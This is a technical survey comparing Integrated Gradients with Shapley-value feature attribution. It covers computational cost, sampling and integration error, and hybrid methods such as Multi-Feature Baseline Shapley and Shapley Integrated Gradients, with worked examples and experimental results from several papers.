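The evidence that the two methods converge as the number of points grows is mixed. For shallow water, they agree more closely on the finer grids than on the coarsest one. For Burgers' equation, agreement is nearly perfect on the coarsest grid and gets worse on finer ones. Some of that decline may be noise in the reference, which is a sampled estimate and gets harder to compute as points are added. Stiller and colleagues attribute IG's good results on most of their problems to the games being close to additive, meaning that the points hardly interact. In that case, the two methods would agree whether there were few points or many.

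They also tested a yes-or-no output, which is 1 if the prediction is closer to its value for the actual input than to its value for the baseline. IG gave zero to every point on every grid because this output has no slope. Their own method trains a second network on the outputs for random coalitions and needs no gradients from the model. On Burgers' equation with 256 points, its attributions for the same output correlated at 0.975 with the reference.

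## What is saved, and how close the results are in practice

Integrated Gradients (IG) saves no computation on a model with five features, but a huge amount on a model that classifies photographs. How close its results come to the Shapley value is harder to establish, because nobody can compute the exact values on the models where the saving matters most.

### Counting model runs

IG computes one gradient per step, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough however many features there are. A gradient typically takes about three times as long as an ordinary run of the model, so 50 steps take about as long as 150 runs. The exact Shapley value needs one run for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. The usual compromise is to average over a random sample of orderings. Each sampled ordering takes n + 1 runs, one at the baseline and one after each feature is switched.

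| Features | Runs for exact Shapley values | Runs for one sampled ordering | Gradients for 50-step IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 50 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 19 | 50 |
| 784 (28 × 28 gray image) | about 10²³⁶ | 785 | 50 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 color image) | about 10⁴⁵³¹³ | 150,529 | 50 |

With seven features or fewer, exact Shapley values take less time than 50 steps of IG. Such small problems are common in business. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider a bank whose forecast of credit losses differs from its previous one. The loan data, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the manual adjustments may all have changed. Five inputs have 32 coalitions, and the bank has already run two of them, so 30 more runs give the exact Shapley values. IG would be hard to use here anyway, because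 there is no halfway point between two versions of a model's code. Mei and Lin compare the methods only by formulas for how much computation each needs, and don't work through an actual forecast.

Text can also be divided into a few large features. *llmSHAP* (2025), a study of explanations for language models, times its methods on 4 to 10 features and uses the standard Shapley value as the benchmark for faster variants.

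For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, Schut and colleagues needed almost 12 minutes per ordering on a standard image classifier. One gradient took 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps of IG take about a second.

Grouping the features also saves runs. With 20 inputs in five groups of four, one can restrict the average to orderings that finish one group before starting the next. By Mei and Lin's formula, this takes at most 1,152 runs instead of 1,048,576. But they point out that the saving comes from using a different rule for dividing the credit, the Owen value, rather than from computing the Shapley value faster. IG also saves runs by using a different rule.

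### Sampling error and the gap

A random sample of orderings may include too many in which a given feature comes early, which causes an error in that feature's estimated Shapley value. This error averages to zero over repeated samples, and using four times as many orderings halves its typical size. IG has no sampling error, but it has an integration error, which extra steps reduce, and it differs from the Shapley value by a gap that remains however many steps are used.

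In the running example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets 125 in one ordering and 215 in the other. Both are 45 away from the Shapley value of 170, so the average over B random orderings has a standard error of 45/√B. The table compares this standard error with the distance between 170 and IG's result, which is computed with the simple sum that takes the gradient at the end of each step.

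| Orderings or steps | Standard error of sampled orderings | Error of IG |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 |

A better integration rule helps more than extra steps. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, gives 180.04 with 50 steps. That removes almost all of the integration error, but the gap of 10 remains.

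Sampling becomes as accurate as IG at about (σ/gap)² orderings, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal contribution across orderings and the gap is the difference between IG and the Shapley value. That is about 20 orderings in this example. If the same ratio held for the photograph, 20 orderings would take almost four hours, while IG would take a second. Despite its permanent error, IG can therefore be closer to the Shapley value than any unbiased estimate the user has time to compute.

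Sampling orderings also provides an error estimate, because the spread of a feature's marginal contributions gives a standard error for its Shapley value. The usual check for IG, whether the attributions add up to the right total, detects only integration error. The same check can't detect errors in attributions from sampled orderings, because those always add up to the right total.

One can estimate the gap for a few chosen features with fairly little computation by sampling the random coalitions in Owen's formula for those features alone. Each draw takes two runs, one with the feature and one without, regardless of the number of features. In the running example, 81 draws would give a standard error of about 5, small enough to make a gap of 10 noticeable. This works well for an important field in a credit model but badly for a single pixel, whose effect may be tiny compared with the variation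 between draws.

### A Shapley value built from observed data

Hama and colleagues tested IG as a substitute for cohort Shapley, another version of the Shapley value. Baseline Shapley runs the model on mixtures of two inputs, some of which are impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Cohort Shapley avoids this by using only observed data. Its value for a coalition is the average output over all observations that are similar to the explained input on every feature in the coalition. The user has to define what counts as similar.

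With no features in the coalition, the value is the model's average output over the whole data set. Each feature that joins narrows the group of inputs being averaged, until usually only the explained input is left. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. The method uses only recorded outputs, so it works even if the model is secret.

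Suppose a lender has scored three applicants and wants to explain why the first scored 10. The second has a similar income but a different level of debt, and scored 4. The third differs from the first in both income and debt, and scored 1.

| Features in the coalition | Applicants left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | all three | 5 |
| Income | first and second | 7 |
| Debt | first | 10 |
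| Both | first | 10 |

If income joins first, it adds 2 and debt adds 3. If debt joins first, it adds 5 and income adds nothing. The cohort Shapley values are therefore 1 for income and 4 for debt.

To apply IG, Hama and colleagues reduce the weight of dissimilar observations gradually instead of dropping them at once. At a point z of the unit cube, an observation's weight is the product of (1 − zⱼ) over the features j on which it differs from the explained input. The function is the weighted average of the outputs:

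v(z) = Σ wᵢ(z) f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(z)

At the corners, every weight is 0 or 1 and v(z) equals the cohort average. In the example, the weights on IG's line are 1 for the first applicant, 1 − t for the second and (1 − t)² for the third. IG gives 1.40 to income and 3.60 to debt, compared with cohort Shapley values of 1 and 4.

The method takes its slopes from this formula rather than from the model, so it also works for binary features and for models whose output jumps. The computation per step is proportional to the number of observations times the number of features, while exact cohort Shapley values still require evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions.

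### A theorem about most of the cube

The fraction's numerator and denominator are both multilinear, but the fraction itself generally isn't. If it were, IG would give exactly the cohort Shapley values. Hama and colleagues prove that the fraction is close to multilinear over most of the cube when there are many features.

The explained input always has weight 1. Every other observation has a weight that is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, and with many factors the product is usually tiny. The bottom of the fraction is then close to 1, which leaves something nearly multilinear. Suppose there are N other observations, each differing from the explained input on at least a fraction a of the n features. For a random point in the cube, the probability that their weights add up to ε or more is at most

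(N²/ε) × exp(−⌊an⌋/4)

where ⌊an⌋ is an rounded down. This is small when the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of observations. With 2,000 observations, 1,024 features, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.3%. With 16 features it is far above 1, so it says nothing.

Hama and colleagues conclude that IG should closely match cohort Shapley when there are many features, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It covers only the part of the cube where the other weights have almost vanished. There, v(z) is almost constant because it is close to the explained input's own output, so nearly all the credit comes from the small remaining part, near the corner where IG's line starts.

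The example of the three applicants shows that the gap can persist with any number of features. If we replace income with 500 features on which the second applicant resembles the first, and debt with 500 on which the two differ, and let the third applicant differ from the first on all 1,000, the theorem applies with an extremely small bound. But the first feature to join from either block has the full effect of that block, and each block is equally likely to supply the first feature overall. The cohort Shapley values therefore still sum to 1 over the income block and 4 over the debt block. On IG's line, the weights of the second and third applicants become (1 − t)⁵⁰⁰ and (1 − t)¹⁰⁰⁰. These fall faster than before, but the third applicant's weight is still the square of the second's, so IG still gives the blocks 1.40 and 3.60.

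Hama and colleagues also work out where such differences come from. The next term in their approximation multiplies the weights of two observations, so a feature on which both differ from the explained input appears squared. Within that term, IG gives a squared feature twice the credit of a feature on which only one observation differs, while the Shapley value gives both features the same credit. Hama and colleagues expect a given feature to appear squared for some pairs of observations and unsquared for others. That might even out some of the differences, but how much depends on the data.

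### How the ranking scores work

Hama and colleagues judge the attributions by how well they rank the features. To compute the insertion score, they start at the baseline and switch on the features from the highest attribution to the lowest. The outputs along the way form a curve, and the score is the area between this curve and a straight line connecting its ends. A good ranking makes the output rise early and gives a high score. For the deletion score, they start at the explained input and remove the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output fall early.

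In the running example, switching on x₁ and then x₂ gives outputs of 0, 125 and 216. The area under this curve is 233 and the area under the straight line is 216, so the insertion score is 17. The deletion score is 107. IG and the Shapley value both rank x₁ first, so they get identical scores, even though x₂'s attribution is 36 under IG and 46 under the Shapley value. Attributions of 1,000 for x₁ and −784 for x₂ would also get the same scores.

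Equal scores therefore don't imply equal attributions, or even the same ranking, because two different rankings can produce curves with the same area. The ranking from the exact Shapley values doesn't always score best either. Hama and colleagues cite an earlier example in which another ranking scores higher.

### Particle collisions and molecules

The first data set describes electron collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A neural network predicts the combined mass of two particles from 16 features, including their momenta, energies and charges. That is few enough features to compute exact cohort Shapley values. Two observations count as similar on a feature if their values differ by no more than 10% of the feature's range.

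Hama and colleagues scored the methods on 2,000 collisions in two ways. The first uses cohort averages as the outputs on the curve, and the second runs the network on mixtures of the baseline and the input being explained.

| Method | Insertion, cohort averages | Deletion, cohort averages | Insertion, mixed inputs | Deletion, mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley, exact | 10.213 | 9.176 | 5.807 | 5.884 |
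| Cohort Shapley, IG version | 9.726 | 8.835 | 6.077 | 6.176 |
| Ordinary IG | 2.260 | 2.192 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| Kernel SHAP | not scored | not scored | 18.535 | 16.752 |
| Random ranking | −0.461 | 0.406 | not scored | not scored |

On cohort averages, the IG version gets 95% of the exact method's insertion score and 96% of its deletion score. The theorem can't explain this, because 16 features are too few for it to apply. On mixed inputs, the IG version scores slightly higher than the exact values, so these scores don't measure how closely it approximates them.

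The comparison of ordinary IG with Kernel SHAP is more relevant to Baseline Shapley. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling coalitions and fitting a weighted linear regression to their outputs. IG's scores are 1.3% lower than Kernel SHAP's on insertion and 2.6% lower on deletion. The choice of baselines probably helped IG. For each collision, Hama and colleagues took the 20 nearest observations that differed from it on every feature, and used the one whose output differed most as the baseline. On a smooth model, the gap between the methods shrinks quickly as the baseline gets closer to the explained input, so a distant baseline could give a worse result.

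The second data set contains molecules described by 1,024 binary features, which record the presence of small chemical structures. The output is logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. Exact cohort Shapley values are impossible to compute here, so Hama and colleagues compared the IG version with random sampling.

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Insertion | Deletion |
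|---|---|---|---|
| 2,049 samples | 0.517 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| 100,000 samples | 14.8 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| 500,000 samples | 74.5 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| IG version, 50 steps | 0.516 | 0.318 | 0.637 |
| IG version, 200 steps | 0.661 | 0.330 | 0.664 |

With 50 steps, the IG version took less than a hundredth of the time needed for the largest sample of orderings and scored about twice as high on insertion. The individual attributions are very small. For one molecule, a predicted difference of 1.35 was divided among the features, and no attribution was larger than about 0.03 in either direction. A little sampling noise is enough to change their ranking, even if every estimate is correct on average.

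This is good evidence that the line quickly gives a useful ranking, but much weaker evidence that it gives the cohort Shapley values. The scores from sampling were still rising at 500,000 samples, so it's unclear whether the exact values would score above or below 0.318.

### Comparisons on small neural networks

In a more direct test, Ancona and colleagues compared the attributions themselves in 2019. They used a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Exact Shapley values took 262,144 runs per input, or about 26 million for the 100 inputs they used. For DNA sequences and handwritten digits, they sampled orderings until the estimates settled. For 50 inputs, this took 45 minutes with the DNA sequences and four hours with the digits. They measured the size of the errors and the agreement in rank. Their own approximation came closer to the Shapley values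 than IG and the other gradient-based methods, which they called "fast but coarse".

Feng and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. In their simulation with five one-variable functions, each feature ranged from −1 to 2 and the baseline was the midpoint, 0.5. On the trained network, the differences between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values were small. They were similar in size for the three features that entered through a ReLU, a cube and an exponential, and even smaller for the other two.

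Their second simulation has eight features that interact:

f = x₁ + … + x₈ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄² + 2 max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5|x₇ + x₈|

On the true function, the methods agree exactly on x₁ and x₂ but can differ on the other six features. On the trained network, the differences were small for x₁ and larger for the other features. These were not much larger than the differences on the true function, which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the interactions the network had learned rather than from the kinks in its ReLU units.

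Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big", but their size depends on the term and the input. For 0.5x₃x₄², the gap on the true function is at most 0.28 in this range, about half the standard deviation of the noise in the data. The gap can be larger for 2 max(x₅, x₆). If x₅ is 2 and x₆ is just below 2, this term rises by 3 from the baseline. IG gives all 3 to x₅, while the Shapley value gives about 1.5 to each feature. A histogram over 100 random inputs can make the differences look small even if a few explanations are this far apart.

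Results on larger inputs vary widely. IG came close to the Shapley value on some of the physical problems that Stiller and colleagues studied, but Schut and colleagues found that on small images of clothing it was further from the Shapley value than a map of all zeros.

### A comparison on language-model features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared IG with SHAP values on features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many parts that are easier to interpret. They trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive.

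Xie and Al-Moubayed found that IG and SHAP gave the same attributions on a linear classifier, as they must if the baselines match. Their other classifier was a network with 116 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. For this network, they averaged each feature's attributions over 2,000 sentences and ranked the features by the size of the average. The rank correlation between IG and SHAP was 0.617.

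The SHAP values for this network came from DeepExplainer, a fast approximation based on the earlier method DeepLIFT, so the moderate agreement here is between IG and estimates of the Shapley value, not exact values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that DeepLIFT's estimates of Baseline Shapley are biased.

The problem is more serious on a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Ancona and colleagues note that DeepExplainer's method is equivalent to DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule when the baseline is fixed at zeros. For a single unit, both this rule and IG divide the change in output among the inputs in proportion to each input's weight times its change. The network's output is a weighted sum of its units, so by linearity the rule and IG give the same attributions for the whole network if they use the same baseline.

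Xie and Al-Moubayed ran IG from a single baseline, the average of 100 background examples, whereas DeepExplainer uses each of the 100 examples as a baseline and averages the results. The correlation of 0.617 therefore almost certainly reflects the choice of baseline and not the difference between the straight line and the orderings.

A proper comparison on this very small network would be easy. With a single baseline, each sampled ordering takes 117 runs of the network, so a thousand orderings would take only 117,000 runs and give a standard error for every feature.

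## Methods that combine orderings with straight segments

Each route that the Shapley value averages over has one straight segment per feature, while Integrated Gradients (IG) uses a single segment along which all the features change together. A route can also have an intermediate number of segments, with a group of features changing together on each. Schut and colleagues averaged over such routes, and on small images their results were much closer to the Shapley value than IG's were. On large photographs, their method takes minutes, while sampling single-feature orderings would take days.

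### Switching on features in groups

Schut and colleagues call the method Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MBS). It puts the n features in an order, cuts the order into groups of m, and switches on one group after another. Within a group, all m features move together along a straight segment, and IG divides the change in output among them. The attribution is the average over all orderings:

MBSᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ Σ IGᵢ( pₖ₋₁ → pₖ )

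The outer sum runs over the orderings and the inner sum over the groups k. The point pₖ is the input with the first k groups at their explained values and the rest at the baseline, and IGᵢ(p → q) is feature i's attribution when IG runs from p to q. Feature i moves in only one group, so the inner sum has one nonzero term. MBS is Baseline Shapley when m = 1, because every segment is then an edge of the cube, and IG when m = n, because there is then only one group. The attributions on each segment add up to the change in the model's output along it, so completeness holds for every m.

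We can work out exactly how fast the gap closes if the model is a sum of functions of one or two features each. Two features in the same group move together, as on IG's line. Two features in different groups move one after the other, and both sequences are equally likely, as in the Shapley value. If m divides n, two given features share a group with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1), so

MBSᵢ = φᵢ + (m − 1)/(n − 1) × ( IGᵢ − φᵢ )

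With many features, this fraction is close to one over the number of segments. Eight segments therefore remove about seven eighths of the gap.

The same formula holds for the cube of a weighted sum, because its three-feature terms are products on which the methods agree. With 51 features of weight 1 and 49 of weight −1, IG was far from the Shapley value. A few segments bring it most of the way:

| Segments | Group size | Credit to each positive feature | Credit to each negative feature |
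|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IG) | 100 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 50 | 28.7 | −29.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 41.1 | −42.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 48.5 | −50.4 |
| 100 (Shapley value) | 1 | 53 | −55 |

Interactions among many features can require more segments. If ten features interact and there are eight groups, at least two of the ten always share a group, so every route still changes some of the interacting features together, as the straight line does.

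### The sampled version

For images, Schut and colleagues sample the orderings. For each random ordering and each group, they pick one random point on the segment and compute the gradient there. Each feature in the group gets its slope at that point times its change. With B orderings, the estimate is

MBSᵢ ≈ (1/B) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( pₖ₋₁ + u(pₖ − pₖ₋₁) )

where k is the group that contains feature i in that ordering and u is a random number between 0 and 1. This estimate is correct on average. An ordering takes n/m gradients, compared with n + 1 ordinary runs for an ordering that switches one feature at a time.

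An estimate from a single random point can be far off. Schut and colleagues give the example of one ReLU unit whose input goes from −2 to 1 and whose output rises from 0 to 1. The feature gets no credit if the random point lies below zero, where the slope is 0, and a credit of 3 if it lies above zero, where the slope of 1 is multiplied by the input change of 3. These average to 1 because the first case is twice as likely as the second, but no single draw gives the right total. Unlike with plain sampled orderings, the user can tell from a wrong total that there are too few samples.

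The time saved depends on the size of the image. The table gives the seconds per ordering on three networks: a small one for Fashion MNIST (28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing) and two standard classifiers for photographs.

| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.333 | 696 | 6,064 |
| 8 segments | 0.014 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 64 segments | 0.197 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
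| 128 segments | 0.395 | 3.70 | 4.48 |

With eight segments, an ordering on the clothing images is 24 times faster than switching pixels one at a time. It is about 3,000 times faster on ResNet50 and more than 21,000 times faster on the Vision Transformer. With 128 segments, it is slower than switching pixels one at a time on the clothing images, because each group has only about six pixels and computing a gradient takes longer than an ordinary run of the model.

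### How close the maps come to the Shapley value

For each of 40 clothing images, Schut and colleagues built a reference map from 10,000 plain orderings, which takes almost an hour per image. A second, independent set of 10,000 orderings gave nearly the same map, so the reference is close to the true Shapley values. They scored other maps by their squared distance from the reference, divided by the squared size of the reference, so that a perfect match scores 0 and a map of all zeros scores 1.

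With eight or more segments and 10,000 orderings, the error was very close to zero. With one segment, which is IG computed at random points on the line, the error stayed above 1.1 regardless of the number of points. IG's map and the Shapley map add up to the same total, so this error comes from dividing the credit differently, not from a difference in overall scale. The improvement roughly matches the formula for pairs, which predicts that the squared error should fall by a factor of about 65 with 784 pixels and eight segments.

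The evidence on photographs is weaker because there is no converged reference. Schut and colleagues could run only 100 plain orderings per image on ResNet50 and 30 on the Vision Transformer, which take 19 and 51 hours at the speeds in the table. MBS showed a persistent error against these references, and they attribute that error to the references themselves. They also compared the maps with those from 10,000 orderings of 128 segments. The error hardly changed beyond 16 segments on the Vision Transformer and 64 on ResNet50, which suggests that shorter segments would add little. But with two segments, it was above 1.1 on both networks. Large image networks therefore seem to need more segments than the small one, and eight may not be enough for ResNet50.

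### A few orderings or one line

These results used thousands of orderings. With only a few, sampling noise competes with the gap, and either method can win.

In the example with 51 positive and 49 negative weights, a positive feature's credit in one sampled ordering of ten segments has a standard deviation of about 75. Three orderings, or 30 gradients, give a typical error of roughly 45, slightly below IG's permanent error of 49. With 100 orderings, the error is about 9, half of which comes from using segments.

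If all 100 weights are equal and positive, however, the straight line would be much more accurate than a few sampled orderings. The features are then interchangeable, so IG gives exactly the Shapley values. In a single sampled ordering, a feature's credit has a standard deviation of almost 90% of its Shapley value, because features that move late get far more credit than those that move early.

On a network that depends on contrasts between pixels, a moderate number of orderings with long segments is therefore likely to approximate the Shapley value better than IG does. On a model that mostly adds up its inputs, the orderings can waste computation. Since IG is the same method with one segment, users can check by comparing the two settings on a handful of inputs.

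### Deletion tests on images

Schut and colleagues also tested how well the maps rank the pixels. In their version of the deletion score, they replaced features with zeros and averaged the predicted probability of the class as they did so, so a lower score is better. They used about 1,000 images per network and ran MBS with eight segments and 1,024 orderings.

| Ranking | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision Transformer |
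|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |
| IG, 256 steps | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG with SmoothGrad, better version | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| MBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

SmoothGrad here averages the maps from 25 noisy copies of the image. Guided IG replaces the straight line with a path that moves the features with the smallest slopes first. MBS had the lowest average on all three networks, although its lead over Guided IG on the Vision Transformer was tiny.

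MBS used 8,192 gradients per image, 32 times as many as plain IG. On ResNet50, MBS takes about four minutes per image and plain IG takes five seconds, while 1,024 plain orderings would take eight days. The extra computation doesn't fully explain MBS's better scores, because IG with SmoothGrad used 6,400 gradients and still did clearly worse.

However, the deletion test favors methods close to the Shapley value. If deletion uses the same baseline as the attributions, every partly deleted image is a corner of the unit cube. The Shapley value is calculated from the model's outputs at all the corners, but IG's straight path passes through only two of them, the baseline and the original image.

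A further experiment on ResNet50 supports this. Schut and colleagues tried five baselines for computing the maps and the same five for replacing deleted pixels. When the two baselines matched, MBS did better than IG in all five comparisons. When they differed, MBS did better in 12 and IG in 8. With maps based on a black image and pixels replaced by white, for example, IG scored 0.080 and MBS 0.183. So MBS ranks pixels better when deleted pixels are replaced with the baseline used to compute its map, but not always when they are replaced with a different one.

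### Running IG from random coalitions

Liu and colleagues combine orderings and lines in another way, by changing IG's starting point. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients (SIG), has four steps:

1. Draw a coalition size and then a random coalition of that size.
2. Set the features in the coalition to their explained values and the rest to the baseline.
3. Run ordinary IG from this mixed input to the explained input.
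4. Repeat for a chosen number of coalitions and average the attributions.

For images, they draw patches of pixels instead of single pixels to form the coalitions, but IG still gives each pixel its own attribution.

In the running example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the coalition has either no features or one. From the empty coalition, IG gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. If x₁ is already on, only x₂ moves, and it gets 91; if x₂ is already on, only x₁ moves, and it gets 215. With both sizes equally likely, the averages are 143.75 for x₁ and 40.75 for x₂.

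These add up to 184.5 instead of 216. A run that starts from a coalition divides only the remaining change in output, so the attributions sum to the output at the explained input minus the average output at the starting points. Liu and colleagues accept this because they want only the features' relative contributions. When scaled up to sum to 216, SIG's attributions are 168.3 and 47.7, much closer to the Shapley values of 170 and 46 than IG's are.

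Taking more samples will not make SIG converge to the Shapley value, because a marginal contribution changes one feature and holds the others fixed, whereas IG moves all the missing features together. For min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1), SIG gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂ even with every coalition included, while the Shapley value gives 0.5 to each. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference as one of two sources of error, along with sampling only some of the coalitions. MBS avoids the problem by following each route from beginning to end and shortening the segments.

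The printed algorithm also draws coalition sizes with the wrong probabilities. Every size has the same total weight in the Shapley formula, so each coalition has a larger weight at the very small and very large sizes, where there are few coalitions. The algorithm uses the weight of a single coalition as the probability of drawing its size, without multiplying by the number of coalitions of that size. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the correct probabilities.

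With 12 features, the empty coalition and the coalitions missing only one feature should make up a sixth of the draws, but under the printed algorithm they make up 89%. Half of these are ordinary IG runs from the baseline. The other half each give credit to only one feature, because only one is left to move. If the features don't interact, ordinary IG supplies 82% of the credit the algorithm assigns, and this share is higher with more features.

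### What the tests of SIG measured

Liu and colleagues compared SIG with exact Shapley values in GridWorld, a toy problem in which an agent earns rewards by moving through a small maze. The features are the agent's possible moves in each position. The value of a set of moves is the highest reward the agent can earn across all orders of those moves. IG is calculated from slopes, so they trained a small neural network to predict these rewards and applied the methods to the network.

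The test used two mazes, with 12 and 20 features, and two reward rules for each. In all four cases, SIG's ranking had a higher average rank correlation with the Shapley values than IG's ranking did from a baseline of zeros, the average input or a random input. Its results also varied less over the ten repetitions. SIG's baselines in this test came from a random 40% of all coalitions, drawn beforehand, so the mix of coalition sizes may have been better than the printed algorithm would give.

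The test supports SIG as a way to rank features, but SIG saves little computation on the smaller maze. It used 200 baselines there. With 20 steps per baseline, that is 4,000 gradients, while exact Shapley values for 12 features need only 4,096 ordinary runs of the model. SIG took 55 seconds on this maze, and IG took under 5. On the larger maze, SIG used 1,500 baselines and took 92 seconds.

For photographs, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 500 images and recorded how often ResNet's predicted class stayed the same. SIG performed about as well as IG from zeros or from the average image, as one would expect if the algorithm mostly reproduces ordinary IG. They also judged SIG's maps to be better by eye, for instance because the maps emphasized a bird more than its surroundings. But the Shapley value doesn't have to match what people find important in a picture, so this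 judgment is little evidence of how close SIG comes to the Shapley value.

### Shapley values where the line crosses a jump

MBS and SIG both need slopes, so neither works on decision trees. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) keeps the single straight line and uses Shapley values only where the output jumps.

They worked at ZestFinance, which builds models for lenders. Its models may combine trees with neural networks and then convert the resulting score into an applicant's rank among all applicants. Such models usually have hundreds or thousands of variables, too many to compute Shapley values exactly.

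The method first finds every point at which the line crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Between these points, the model changes smoothly and ordinary IG applies. At each crossing, the method assigns the jump in output to the features whose thresholds the line crosses there. If only one feature crosses, it gets the whole jump. If k features cross at once, the method evaluates the model with each feature just before or just after its threshold, in all 2ᵏ combinations, and splits the jump among the features using the Shapley formula for k players. The credits then add up to the full change in output.

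For the earlier tree that outputs 1 if x₁ is at least 3 and x₂ is at least 0.8, the method gives x₂ all the credit because the line from (0, 0) to (5, 1) crosses x₂'s threshold last. If we lower that threshold to 0.6, the line crosses both thresholds at once, and each feature gets half the credit. If we lower it slightly further, x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit in all three cases.

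Generalized Integrated Gradients extends IG to trees but does not generally bring it closer to the Shapley value. Merrill and colleagues prove that it is the only method that satisfies their axioms, one of which requires attributions to depend only on the model's behavior on and right next to the path. Baseline Shapley violates this axiom because it uses the model's outputs at corners far from the path.

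In their own work, only a few in a thousand crossings involved more than one feature, which kept the Shapley calculations small. Binary features could be an exception. Trees usually split a 0/1 feature at 0.5, so all the binary features that change cross their thresholds together, halfway along the line. If every feature is binary, the combinations around that point are all the corners of the cube, so the method gives exactly the Shapley value but needs all 2ⁿ evaluations.

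Merrill and colleagues applied the method to a neural network and a set of randomized trees that predict forest types, both separately and combined. This showed that it can handle mixed models, but they didn't compare its attributions with exact Shapley values. They argue that their attributions are objective, whereas Shapley values depend on an arbitrary choice of how to represent absent features. This is less of an advantage over Baseline Shapley, where the only choice is the baseline, because their method also needs a starting point.

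### Separate lines for each coalition

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) also samples orderings and runs IG, but starts every line at the baseline. When feature i joins a coalition, i and the whole coalition move together from the baseline, and the method records only i's share. It averages these shares with the Shapley weights and can give extra weight to coalitions that stay near the baseline.

The recorded shares don't fit together into complete routes. Fanale proves that, without the extra weighting, the method distributes only 1/d of the value of a product of d different features. For example, the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 4x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + 2x₂x₃ rises by 11 between a baseline of zeros and (1, 1, 1), but the attributions add up to 8.5, because half of the 5 that comes from the products is missing. This function is multilinear, so ordinary IG gives the exact Shapley values of 3.5, 6 and 1.5, while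 the method without the extra weighting gives 2.75, 4.5 and 1.25.

*GRALIS* adds a formula for the credit its attributions miss on multilinear functions, and a bound on the error from using finitely many orderings and steps. On a network that classifies breast tissue, the sum of the attributions differed from the full change in output by about 0.40.

### Estimating gradients from outputs alone

*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone and adds them up along a path, which gives unbiased estimates of the Shapley values. The method works for any type of input and for models whose internals are hidden. An earlier paper, *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023), also estimates gradients from queries.

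Cai and colleagues call the connection with the Shapley value surprising, but Owen's formula makes it easier to understand. Since IG on the multilinear extension gives the Shapley value, it is enough to estimate the extension's slopes from the model's outputs at random coalitions. If each feature is on with probability t, then

∂M/∂zᵢ (t, …, t) = E[ v(S) × (sᵢ − t) ] / ( t(1 − t) )

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is in the random coalition S and 0 if not. The formula compares outputs with and without feature i, but it doesn't require a separate pair of runs for each feature. Every output contributes to the estimates for all n features at once. Cai and colleagues give a similar reason for their method's advantage over the usual sampling, which they argue can waste information by computing marginal contributions. The formula also has a weakness, because near the ends of the line t(1 − t) is close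 to zero and the individual terms can become very large.

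## Whether the Shapley value is the right standard

Using Integrated Gradients (IG) as a stand-in for the Shapley value means treating the Shapley value as correct and every departure from it as an error. We can't confirm this by measurement, because nobody can observe how much of a prediction truly belongs to one pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues found that in every experimental test they could think of, a bad score might come from the attribution method, the model, or the altered inputs used in the test. They therefore argued from axioms, as people usually do for the Shapley value.

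### What both methods guarantee

Sundararajan and Najmi list five properties that both methods have: completeness, linearity, zero credit for unused features, symmetry (equal credit for interchangeable features with equal values) and indifference to linear changes of units. These properties don't single out one method, because the simple average of IG and the Shapley value also has all five. In the running example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, that average gives 175 and 41.

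### Two properties that no method combines

The properties that separate IG from the Shapley value come from a problem in economics, in which participants who demand different amounts of something share the joint cost.

Demand monotonicity requires that raising a feature never reduce its attribution if the output never falls when that feature rises. IG violates this rule on the minimum of two features, but the Shapley value always satisfies it. In each ordering, a feature's credit is the output just after its switch minus the output just before, and only the output after the switch depends on the feature's explained value. IG can violate the rule because changing one explained value changes the direction of the whole line, so IG takes the slopes at different points.

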